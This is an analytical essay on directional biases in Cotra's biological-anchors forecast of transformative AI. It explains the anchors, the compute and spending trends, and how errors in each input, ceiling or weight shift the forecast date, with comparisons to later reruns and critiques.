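# Directional biases in anchor-based estimates of AI timelines

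## What does an anchor-based estimate compute, and what counts as a bias in it?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when some advanced form of artificial intelligence will arrive. To make an anchor-based estimate, the forecaster picks a reference quantity, called the anchor, which is most often something about the human brain. The forecaster uses the anchor to guess how much computation a powerful AI system would need, then works out when that much computation will be cheap enough for somebody to buy.

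The approach is older than the current wave of machine learning. In an interview with Daniel Filan, the researcher Ajeya Cotra described a 1990s tradition that she associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. Its followers estimated the computing power of a brain, extrapolated the falling price of computation, and expected human-level AI once a brain's worth of hardware cost $1,000 or $10,000, which put the date between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thinks those dates were too early, because a computer powerful enough to run a mind is no use until someone finds the right program, and finding it also takes resources.

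Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually shortened to Bio Anchors, estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from AI and would spend its money differently if transformative AI had a serious chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years. The report is a draft, and she warned in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the figures were "very much in flux". It still became the standard example of the method, though Scott Alexander judges in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) that its headline date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

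### The event

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra told Filan that this could be measured as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and with TAI it would double every two and a half. This definition doesn't specify how the software would work. Cotra needed something more concrete for her calculation, so she used a single trained model that would cause this acceleration if many copies of it worked across the economy.

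Others who use Cotra's numbers forecast different events. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, means AI that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological advance. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts about a year in which world output exceeds its previous high by more than 15%, about half the growth rate Cotra had in mind. Two published dates may therefore differ partly because they refer to different events.

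### The computation required

For each future year, the model compares the computation that training would require with the computation someone would pay for. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication.

Cotra begins with the methods of 2020. Her central estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about one operation per synapse per second. She then raises it tenfold. Human designs tend to be roughly 100 times less efficient than evolved ones, but she reduces that factor to 10 because a transformative model could skip some of what a brain does. This gives a model that runs at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much material as a person handles in a second. Existing networks have a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which Cotra uses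 to estimate about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

The cost of training is then

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where F is the computation per subjective second, P the number of parameters, and KP^α the number of pieces of feedback needed to set them. The exponent α is about 0.8, so the need for data grows a little more slowly than the model does. H is the effective horizon length, meaning how much simulated experience the model must go through before each useful piece of feedback. Cotra's examples in the interview with Filan make it plain enough. A language model guesses the next word and learns at once whether it was right; a system that plays the video game StarCraft has to finish a ten-minute match; an animal under natural selection yields one data point per life.

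Nobody knew which of these a transformative model would resemble, and Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty, with anything from one second to several years plausible. She therefore splits the brain-sized network into three anchors. Epoch AI, a research group that published a walk-through of the report, gives their ranges as 1 to 1,000 seconds for the short horizon, 1,000 to a million for the medium, and a million to a billion for the long. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints are about 30 seconds, eight hours and one year. Training compute is proportional to H, so each step up requires a thousand times as much, from somewhere above 10³¹ FLOP for the short horizon to somewhere below 10³⁸ for the long.

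The other three anchors derive the total differently. Under the lifetime anchor, training takes roughly as much computation as one brain performs while growing up, which is about 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 years before Cotra's upward adjustments. Under the evolution anchor, it takes as much as all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra estimates this by multiplying about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²⁵ FLOP per second, a rate that assumes the average ancestor computed about as fast as a nematode worm and had 10²¹ contemporaries. The genome anchor gives a total between these two. It is based on a model that computes as fast as the brain-sized network but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

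| Anchor | Reference quantity | Typical requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ to 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, genome-sized parameter count | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
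| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after weeks to years | 10³⁷ to 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None suffices | Requirement above every anchor | not estimated | 10% |

A weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor describes the training run that would work with the least compute. (Epoch AI's walk-through swaps the short-horizon and long-horizon weights.) She set the weights partly from the top down, putting 90% on the evolution anchor's compute or less being enough, then 80% on the long-horizon anchor's compute or less, and dividing the rest by judgment. She allows that a reasonable person might put 25% on "none suffices", or only a third on the long-horizon anchor's compute or less being enough. She told Filan that equal weights on all six anchors barely moved the median but gave quite different probabilities for the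 first five or ten years.

The StarCraft system AlphaStar used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much compute were enough for a transformative model, somebody would presumably have built one already. Cotra therefore also sets the probability of a requirement that low to about zero and discounts everything up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one. There is a separate and much larger dispute about whether the anchors themselves are too high or too low.

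### The computation somebody would buy

The model projects the comparison forward from 2020 using three trends. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes each as an exponential that flattens towards a ceiling.

Algorithmic progress lowers the amount of compute required. In Hadshar's list of the original settings, the requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Cotra reasoned that when training already needs little compute, there is less inefficiency left to remove, so the anchors with low requirements improve more slowly and reach their limit sooner. She deliberately assumed slower progress than the 16-month halving time measured for image recognition, because researchers had been competing on exactly that measure and nobody can yet compete to reduce the compute needed to train a transformative model.

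The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after six orders of magnitude.

Spending on the largest single training run jumps to $1 billion in 2025 and reaches about $100 billion in 2040. Cotra describes this as a doubling time of about two years, but the model uses 2.5 years, and the two dollar figures imply a value in between. Spending is eventually capped at 1% of the largest country's GDP, which grows by 3% a year. She based the cap on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

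A rough sum for 2040 shows how the parts fit. At AlphaStar's price a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Eight halvings of the price between 2020 and 2040 multiply that by 256, so $100 billion buys about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Over the same 20 years the medium-horizon requirement, halving every two years, falls a thousandfold to 3 × 10³¹, which is still ten times too dear. The short-horizon requirement improves more slowly, with a halving every three years, but it started far lower. It falls from about 3 × 10³¹ to 3 × 10²⁹, a tenth of what the money buys. (The sum ignores the flattening of the curves, so it is a little generous.) If each anchor were a single number, the answer for 2040 would be yes on the short horizon and no on the medium. In fact each is a broad distribution, and the model adds up the portions that fall within reach:

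$$P(\text{affordable by year } Y) = \sum_i w_i \Pr\left[R_i(Y) \le D(Y)\,C(Y)\right]$$

Here wᵢ is an anchor's weight, Rᵢ(Y) is its requirement after algorithmic progress, D(Y) is the number of dollars available to spend, and C(Y) is the FLOP that a dollar buys. The six weights add up to 90%. Cotra assigns the remaining 10% to no TAI this century, a choice she calls somewhat conservative, so no assumptions about the trends can raise the probability of TAI by 2100 above 90%.

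### Which published figures are output and which are judgment

According to Hadshar, the model with Cotra's best-guess settings gives probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Epoch AI reports 47% by 2050, along with a 10th percentile of 2031, a median of 2052 and a 90th percentile after 2100. These figures are all model outputs, whereas the commonly quoted median of 2050 is Cotra's own judgment, a round number that doesn't imply precision.

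Other summaries mix values from the model's curve with rounded figures. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the best guess as 18% by 2036, a median of 2050 and 80% by 2100. The 18% fits the model's curve between 2030 and 2050, while the other two figures are rounded. Karnofsky's own figures are even rounder, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. A difference of two or three years between such figures is not evidence that anyone changed their mind.

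### Affordable is not the same as here

The output is an affordability date, the year in which someone could and would pay for the training run. Cotra openly uses it as a stand-in for the year TAI arrives. She told Filan that TAI could come later if the money is available but suitable data or training environments are not. It could come sooner if several specialised systems together do the job before any single model can.

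So the forecast can be wrong in two ways. An input may be wrong, for instance because the price of computation falls more slowly than the model assumes. The affordability date is then wrong too, which price data can eventually show. Or every input may be right, but something outside the model makes TAI arrive earlier or later than that date, an error that better price data won't reveal.

A forecasting tournament that Hadshar describes shows how far apart the two dates can be in one person's mind. The organisers put superforecasters' predictions of prices, spending and algorithmic progress into Cotra's model, kept her anchors, and got a 35% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2070. When asked directly for the chance of TAI by 2070, the median superforecaster said 3.75%. Some of that gap must come from rejecting the anchors, which the tournament never asked about, but the 35%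 still doesn't represent what these forecasters believe about TAI.

### Bias and spread

A bias is an error in a particular direction, so wide uncertainty is not by itself a bias. Cotra's distribution for the computation required spans about 22 orders of magnitude. That width reflects uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether the middle of the distribution is too high or too low.

A bias, which shifts the whole forecast earlier or later, is easy to confuse with overconfidence if one looks at a single year. If the brain computes ten times as much as Cotra thought, the requirement under every brain-based anchor rises and the probability of transformative AI falls for every year, so her forecast was biased early. If instead her median is right but she was too sure of it, widening the distribution raises the probability for 2030 and lowers it for 2090. A critic who checked only 2030 would conclude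 that the forecast was biased late, and one who checked only 2090 would conclude that it was biased early. Some criticism of the report is only about overconfidence. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, for example, questions whether the report's arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

Cotra told Filan that the error from outside the model is considerable but probably smaller than the spread within it. That may well be right, but even a modest error in one direction moves the median, while a symmetrical spread leaves it unchanged, however wide it is. The model also treats spending and the price of computation as single paths with no spread around them, so a mistake in either shifts the estimated date without being reflected in the error bars.

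### "Aggressive" and "conservative"

Most of this literature uses "aggressive" for a forecast that puts TAI sooner and "conservative" for one that puts it later, as Karnofsky defines them. These terms can confuse readers, because someone preparing for a dangerous technology might think it conservative to assume it arrives early. The same words also name scenarios that Cotra tilted on purpose. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives medians of 2040 for her aggressive settings and 2090 for her conservative ones, on either side of 2050. She uses these scenarios to mark out a plausible range, not to admit an error. Cotra also applies "conservative" to single assumptions, as when she says that the long-horizon anchor errs in that direction.

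The terms "too early" and "too late" are safer because they describe the forecast rather than its inputs. A forecast is too early if it gives too high a probability of arrival by a given year, and too late if it gives too low a probability. Overestimating an input can bias the forecast in either direction. For example, overestimating the computation required makes the forecast too late, while overestimating what companies will spend makes it too early.

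## How many years does an error in each input move the forecast?

A single division gives a rough answer. Let D be the gap between the computation that training requires and the computation somebody can buy, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Let g be the number of orders of magnitude by which that gap closes each year. The wait until the training run is affordable is then

$$T = \frac{D}{g}, \qquad g = \log_{10}(s \times c \times a)$$

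where s is the yearly growth in spending, c the yearly growth in FLOP per dollar, and a the yearly gain from better algorithms. The product of the three is the growth in effective compute, meaning physical computation multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander puts the gap between existing and required training compute at about twelve orders of magnitude. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The medium-horizon anchor, near the middle of Cotra's distribution, requires 3 × 10³⁴, about 11.5 orders of magnitude more. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, has a median requirement of 10³⁶, which would make the gap thirteen orders of magnitude.

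Alexander also says that Cotra's projections amounted to growth of 3.6 times a year and that the real figure has been 10.7. Whether 10.7 is right is a matter for the evidence on trends. The arithmetic is

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} = \frac{12}{0.556} \approx 21.6 \text{ years}, \qquad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} = \frac{12}{1.029} \approx 11.7 \text{ years}$$

Counting from 2020, that means about 2042 at the slower rate and about 2032 at the faster one. John Crox reran Davidson's full model with the observed rates and got 2030, so the division is a reasonable approximation.

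It is less accurate for Cotra's own forecast, giving 2042 instead of her model's 2052, because growth in her model isn't constant. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, Cotra expected a rapid scale-up until 2025 and slower growth after it. For the medium-horizon anchor, her halving and doubling times from 2025 on give a g of about 0.39, or growth of roughly 2.5 times a year, and the trends later flatten.

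### Errors in the starting point

A level error is a one-time mistake in a starting value or in the compute requirement. An error of x orders of magnitude moves the forecast by x/g years, where g is growth in orders of magnitude per year, regardless of the gap between the starting value and the requirement. A tenfold error moves it by 1.8 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year, 1.0 year if growth is 10.7-fold, and 2.6 years at Cotra's settings for the period after 2025.

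Cotra found a real one in 2022. Her report had started from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, and Hadshar lists her three reasons for thinking this too low. The report's reference chip was Nvidia's V100, while the newer A100 was two to three times as powerful. The prices were rental prices, and big companies pay two to three times less. The report also assumed that a training run uses a third of a chip's theoretical speed, and that share had since risen to about half. Together these come to

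$$2.5 \times 2.5 \times 1.5 \approx 9.4$$

or 0.97 orders of magnitude. The correction is worth 1.7 years at growth of 3.6 times a year, 0.9 years at 10.7 times, and 2.5 years at the post-2025 settings. The original forecast was too late by that much. (The rise in chip use is arguably progress that happened after 2020 and not a mistake about 2020, but it is the smallest of the three factors.) Cotra left the rate of price decline alone. In the same update she moved her own median from 2050 to 2040, so this correction can account for about a quarter of the move at most.

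Another level error pointed the other way. Research published in 2022 suggested that the data needed for training grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters, whereas Cotra's exponent of 0.8 implies that it grows more slowly. A commenter in *Training compute optimal large language models*, an online discussion of that research, calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than the existing ones would need ten times as much computation as Cotra's formula gives, because 100,000 to the power 0.2 is ten. The commenter put the delay at "on the order of a few years", which agrees with the 2.6 years that the division gives. A reply pointed out that the same research lets developers reach any given level of performance with less computation, which should make the date earlier. Which effect is larger depends on whether the forecaster fixes the size of the model in advance, as Cotra's brain-based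 anchors do, or fixes the performance and lets the size vary.

Cotra told Filan that the brain's computing speed is the most important number to get right, followed by the effective horizon length. Computing speed enters her formula twice. If the brain computes ten times faster, the network does ten times more work per subjective second and also has ten times more parameters, which need 10^0.8 times more data. The requirement under the three neural network anchors therefore rises by 1.8 orders of magnitude, which moves the date by 4.6 years instead of the 2.6 years for a single order of magnitude. Horizon length enters the formula only once, but its plausible range spans nine orders of magnitude.

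### Errors in the growth rate

An error in the growth rate accumulates each year, so its effect on the forecast depends on the size of the gap to be closed. If the gap is twelve orders of magnitude, growth of 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6 makes the forecast date about ten years earlier. The same correction makes it seven years earlier under the short-horizon anchor, where the gap is about 8.5 orders of magnitude, and fifteen years earlier under the evolution anchor, where it is 18. Hadshar makes a similar point about Cotra's full model, that for someone who thinks the requirement is low, even very pessimistic trends are compatible with transformative AI arriving soon.

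This bears on a disagreement about what went wrong with the report. Alexander blames the growth rate, especially the part that comes from algorithms. He says the differences between the horizon anchors are small compared with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the compute requirement was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

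Alexander's own numbers don't support his claim about the horizons. Neighbouring horizon anchors differ by three orders of magnitude, which is 5.4 years at growth of 3.6 times a year. The short and long anchors differ by 10.8 years, slightly more than the shift from the whole growth-rate error. He has a stronger case that the high and low anchors roughly cancel, so that keeping only the medium-horizon one hardly changes the result. But that depends on where Cotra centred her distribution, which his critics dispute.

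To move the forecast by ten years, as the error in the growth rate does, the requirement would have to be wrong by 5.5 orders of magnitude (ten years at 0.556 orders a year), a factor of about 300,000. At least one forecaster believes it is wrong by about that much. Daniel Kokotajlo has said that if he keeps all of Cotra's trends and replaces only her distribution for the requirement, the median comes out around 2030. In her model the largest training run of 2030 has a little under 10²⁸ FLOP, and algorithms have improved by something like a factor of ten since 2020. His median requirement must therefore be near 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, between five and six orders below hers. Correcting either the growth rate or the requirement can produce a date around 2030, so the date alone doesn't show which correction is right.

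### Errors in the ceilings

As Cotra's trends reach their ceilings, g falls, and the same level error costs more years. For the medium-horizon anchor she allowed algorithms to improve by three orders of magnitude from the 2020 level, which takes about 20 years at her rate. Spending reaches its cap in the 2040s and then grows only with GDP, and price improvements run out around 2070. With sharp corners in place of her gradual curves, the effect looks like this:

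| Period | What still grows | g (orders of magnitude a year) | Cost of a tenfold level error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to about 2040 | Algorithms, spending, FLOP per dollar | 0.39 | 2.6 years |
| Until the late 2040s | Spending, FLOP per dollar | 0.24 | 4.2 years |
| Until about 2070 | GDP, FLOP per dollar | 0.13 | 7.5 years |
| After about 2070 | GDP | 0.013 | 78 years |

So a tenfold error that barely changes a forecast of transformative AI in the 2030s can push a forecast for the 2070s past 2100. The date when spending reaches its cap is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* forecast that the largest training run would cost more than $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021, around 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062.

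Setting the ceiling on algorithmic progress too low makes the forecast too late, and it can also hide an error in the rate. The rate of 10.7 times a year is the product of 3.6 for physical computation (coincidentally also Cotra's projected total) and 3.0 for algorithms. Over 11.7 years, algorithms improving threefold a year contribute about 5.6 of the twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra's ceiling for the medium-horizon anchor is three orders, which algorithms would reach in a little over six years. Physical computation would have to supply the other nine, and T would be about 16 years instead of 11.7.

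With Cotra's slower changes in spending and prices, algorithms improving at her original rate reach their ceiling by the time the medium-horizon run becomes affordable, so faster algorithmic progress doesn't change the date. Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current views. That's roughly true in the simple division, but Cotra's model would also have needed higher ceilings.

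### Errors in the weights

The division handles one requirement at a time, whereas the model mixes six. If a critic moves some weight Δw from the long-horizon to the short-horizon anchor, the probability for year Y changes by

$$\Delta P(Y) = \Delta w \left[ F_{\text{short}}(Y) - F_{\text{long}}(Y) \right]$$

where F is the probability that the anchor's requirement is affordable by that year. Suppose Δw is ten percentage points. In 2025 almost nothing changes, because neither run is affordable. Around 2040 a typical short-horizon run is within budget and a typical long-horizon run is far outside it, so the forecast rises by something approaching ten points. By 2100 both are mostly within reach, and the change has nearly vanished. Weight taken from the evolution anchor behaves differently, because that anchor is still doubtful in 2100 and the far tail moves as well.

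The slope of the curve determines how many years a ten-point change in probability moves the median. Cotra's probability rises from 8% in 2030 to 46% in 2050, nearly two points a year, and then to 78% over the next fifty years, about 0.6 points a year. Adding ten points near the middle therefore makes the median about five years earlier, while removing ten makes it about fifteen years later.

The slope and the formula together explain why equal weights on all six anchors changed Cotra's early probabilities but barely moved her median. If the six share her 90% evenly, each gets 15%, which triples the weight on the lifetime anchor, the only one whose typical requirement is affordable by 2030. Near the median, that increase largely offsets the halving of the medium-horizon weight. Cotra told Filan that using only the three neural network anchors, weighted equally, also gave a similar result.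 She was most confident in the median, but Open Philanthropy cared more about the early tail, where the weights matter most. Almost all the criticism she had received by then was about the weights, which she thought appropriate because they were so subjective.

### Three published tests

Cotra's sensitivity analysis gave 2040 as the most aggressive plausible median and 2080 as the most conservative. (The 2090 in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* is ten years later.) The range extends ten years before 2050 and thirty years after it, as expected when dividing by g. If g is 50% larger, the 30 years from 2020 to 2050 become 20 and the date is 2040, while halving g makes them 60 and the date 2080. One of her conservative settings was a largest training run of $300 million in 2025 instead of $1 billion. That change alone delays the forecast by only 1.3 years at the post-2025 rate, so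 most of the delay must come from the other settings.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems, reran the model in 2022 and got a median of 2036. He made four kinds of change:

- The requirement halves every 1.3 to 1.6 years, where Cotra had 2 to 3.5.
- The price of computation halves every 2.8 years instead of 2.5, which pushes the date later.
- A transformative model needs about a third of the brain's computing speed, where Cotra had ten times the brain's speed.
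- Sixteen points of weight move from the evolution and genome anchors to the other four.

Hobbhahn's changes moved the median from 2052 to 2036, and the smaller model size probably accounts for much of that shift. Reducing model size by 1.5 orders of magnitude lowers the compute requirement by 2.7 orders of magnitude, because a smaller model also needs less data. That accounts for six or seven of the sixteen years. The 10th percentile moved by about seven years, from 2032 to 2025, and the 75th by 33 years, from 2085 to 2052. The late part of the distribution moved most, as expected given the ceilings.

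The remaining rerun used inputs from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, and 89 experts on existential risks. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median inputs moved the model's median to about 2090. Their most aggressive inputs gave about 2065, and their most conservative inputs gave a date after 2100.

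The table shows how errors in each input move the forecast from a simplified version of the medium-horizon anchor. This version assumes that algorithmic progress has reduced the required training compute by the full three orders of magnitude before the training run becomes affordable. With Cotra's 2020 inputs, it forecasts 2045.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters | Shift if only this input changes |
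|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | 6 years later |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 11 years later |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 1 year earlier |
| Halving time of price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 5 years later |
| Halving time of requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | None |
| All five together | | | 35 years later |

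The simplified dates, 2045 and about 2080, are each seven to ten years earlier than the full model's, because the full model's curves flatten gradually. But the delay between the two dates is about right, and so is the ranking of the inputs. Hadshar also found that the doubling time of spending affected the forecast more than any other single input.

The delays from making each change separately add up to 21 years, but making all the changes together delays the forecast by 35. When spending grows slowly, each order of magnitude missing from the starting budget takes longer to make up, and slow price declines lengthen the delays from both. For the same reason, the combined effect of several biases can't be found by measuring each one in years against Cotra's original settings and adding up the results.

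The experts' inputs tended to be about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, but the two groups' median inputs produced similar outputs. The experts' most aggressive inputs, however, gave a 51% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2050, compared with 32% for the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs.

### Fixed values where there should be a spread

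Hobbhahn also argued that the halving times for price and algorithms, which Cotra entered as single numbers, should be distributions that change over time. He said the model is overconfident without them.

Dividing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude by a g of 0.556 gives a wait of 21.6 years. If g were 50% higher, the wait would be 14 years, and if it were 50% lower, 43 years. Uncertainty about g therefore puts more probability on both early and late dates, and stretches the forecast further on the late side. Hobbhahn added this kind of uncertainty by hand in his personal 2022 forecast, which was more spread out than his rerun and had a median of 2041, five years later.

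Alexander thinks that distributions would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which would have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. That depends on which inputs got a distribution. When the Forecasting Research Institute varied the halving time of the requirement as a robustness check in its rerun, the output hardly moved. An analyst who gave Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress a distribution but left her ceilings fixed might well have concluded that algorithms were among the least important inputs in the model.

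## Do the anchors overstate or understate the computation needed?

The middle of Cotra's distribution is about twelve orders of magnitude above the computation used to train GPT-3. The GPT-3 figure is known, but Cotra's depends on several guesses, any of which could be too high or too low.

### From the brain to a training run

In Cotra's formula for the three neural network anchors, the number of pieces of feedback, with her central values and the constant of 1,700 that she uses in a worked example, comes to

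$$KP^{\alpha} \approx 1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^{14})^{0.8} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{14}$$

or about two pieces of feedback per parameter. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, training costs about 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for every second of horizon. A 32-second horizon gives 2 × 10³² FLOP and a one-year horizon 2 × 10³⁸. Her published medians are somewhat lower, presumably because she multiplied whole distributions instead of central values.

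Cotra's first guess is that the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each one fires between 0.1 and 2 times a second. If one operation per firing is enough, the brain performs between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra's figure is near the top of that range, which would make her forecast too late. But one operation may not be enough, because nobody knows how much of the detail in a neuron's electrical activity matters for thinking. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude), Kokotajlo (2021) estimates the computation needed to simulate a brain with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the electrical currents in each neuron. The simulation needs 1.2 million FLOP per second per neuron, or about 10¹⁷ for the whole brain.

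The tenfold allowance for less efficient machines rests on a comparison by Paul Christiano, who found that human technologies tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. Cotra took the bottom of that range, so the comparison leaves more room for a higher requirement than for a lower one. AlphaStar is slight evidence for a lower requirement. According to Kokotajlo, it has about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses, yet it beats nearly all human players at StarCraft. But it can't do most of what a bee does, so it's hard to tell how much this comparison shows.

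Cotra estimates a model's parameter count from its speed. She notes that ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. She assumes that a transformative model would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, which covers the rates at which synapses fire and people read or react. A model with her assumed speed could then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She leans towards the low end, at 3 × 10¹⁴, because developers need less data if they can manage with fewer parameters. Some developers have instead built mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each input and so have more parameters for the same amount of computation.

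### Chinchilla

The 2022 finding that data needs grow in direct proportion to parameters came from DeepMind's work on a language model called Chinchilla. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 20 per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on much less text with roughly the same computation. This meant that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text.

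If the model's size is fixed at 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the estimated date moves later, because 20 pieces of feedback per parameter comes to 6 × 10¹⁵ pieces. Cotra interpreted the result this way. The date moves earlier if performance is fixed instead.

A better training recipe can't delay AI, since developers can keep using the old one. But it can change a forecaster's mind about what the old recipe would have achieved. Someone who thinks a brain is trained about as well as its size allows may conclude that a brain-sized network trained the old way would have been less capable than a brain, in which case the 2020 estimate of the computation needed was always too low.

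The case for a later date assumes that machines need to match the brain's size, even though they clearly need far more data than it does. A person reaches adulthood on about 10⁹ seconds of experience, six million times less than 6 × 10¹⁵. The case for an earlier date doesn't need this assumption and is stronger.

The table below shows how far each input could move the requirement from the medium-horizon anchor. A tenfold change in the brain's speed or the allowance for machines moves the requirement by 1.8 orders of magnitude, because both also set the number of parameters. The low value for the allowance comes from Hobbhahn's rerun of the model.

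| Input | Central value | Low alternative | High alternative | Change in requirement (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's speed, FLOP per second | 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | −3.6 to +3.6 |
| Model's speed relative to the brain | 10 | 1/3 | 1,000 | −2.7 to +3.6 |
| Parameters, at a given speed | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | −1.2 to +2.0 |
| Feedback per parameter | 2 | none proposed | 20 | 0 to +1.0 |
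| Effective horizon length | 9 hours | 1 second | 32 years | −4.5 to +4.5 |

### The case for a long horizon

Effective horizon length has the widest range in the table and alone accounts for the seven orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and long-horizon medians.

Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly current methods learn. AlphaStar played 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while a professional player trains for a few years. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Cotra reasoned that a model able to transform the economy would have to learn unfamiliar work about as quickly as people do. Decades of use had not made stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, nearly that efficient.

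She therefore expected researchers to turn to meta-learning, which trains a model to be a good learner. Each piece of feedback then comes from a whole attempt to master a skill, which might take weeks or months. Natural selection seems to have shaped human learning in a similar way, with feedback arriving once a generation.

Meta-learning had achieved little by 2020, and Cotra worked out whether that counted against her argument. Suppose that a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and a speed of 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, must become able to learn any new video game in an hour. The formula gives

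$$3{,}600 \times 10^{11} \times 1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^{9})^{0.8} \approx 2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or about $200 million at her 2020 price. Nobody had much reason to spend that on video games, so the lack of such a model wasn't strong evidence that the approach fails.

### Why reviewers thought it too long

Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation used in training. The model would learn most of its useful concepts from prediction, where feedback is immediate, and would then need only a little practice on long tasks.

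If a model trains on a trillion pieces of feedback that each require one second of experience, adding a million that each require an hour (3.6 × 10⁹ seconds in total) raises the average from 1 second to 1.004. So a developer could train a model on many hour-long tasks and still have an effective horizon of about a second. But if one piece in a hundred had to come from a year-long task, the average would be at least three and a half days, well into the medium range.

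Cotra also tried a model in which the shortest timescale takes a fixed fraction of the data and each longer one takes the same fraction of what remains. Nobody had measured that fraction. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if it is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%. That is a difference of five orders of magnitude, or about 13 years at the growth rate she assumes after 2025.

Cotra listed several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward behaviour they expect to be useful later, as adults do with a child's homework. Developers can break long reasoning into short steps and train those. Some long-range skills are simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, for instance, played games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of about two minutes. Cotra expected these techniques to take years to prepare, which made a horizon of minutes more plausible for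 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more probable over time, but her model kept their probabilities fixed. By her own account, this clearly biases its estimates toward dates that are too late, though she did not estimate by how much.

In 2022 she went further and gave significant weight to a new anchor, in which training takes about as much computation as scaling an ordinary language model up to roughly brain size. Its horizon is about one second, compared with 32 seconds for the middle of the short-horizon anchor. That lowers the requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude, to somewhere between 3 × 10²⁹ and 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

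Her main reason was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. New evidence on meta-learning, which she still thought would take a lot of computation, had little to do with it. She now thought that a system that automates most AI research could bring about the rest of the transformation, and that it would mostly write code, for which there is plenty of data and quick feedback. A critic who doubts that automating AI research would be enough can therefore reject the new anchor without disputing any claim about training.

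### Two kinds of horizon

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander tests Cotra's anchors against task time horizons from METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate. By early 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. Alexander concludes that this rules out the "seconds" anchor. He thinks a horizon of years is also unlikely to be necessary, since people can split most projects into shorter pieces.

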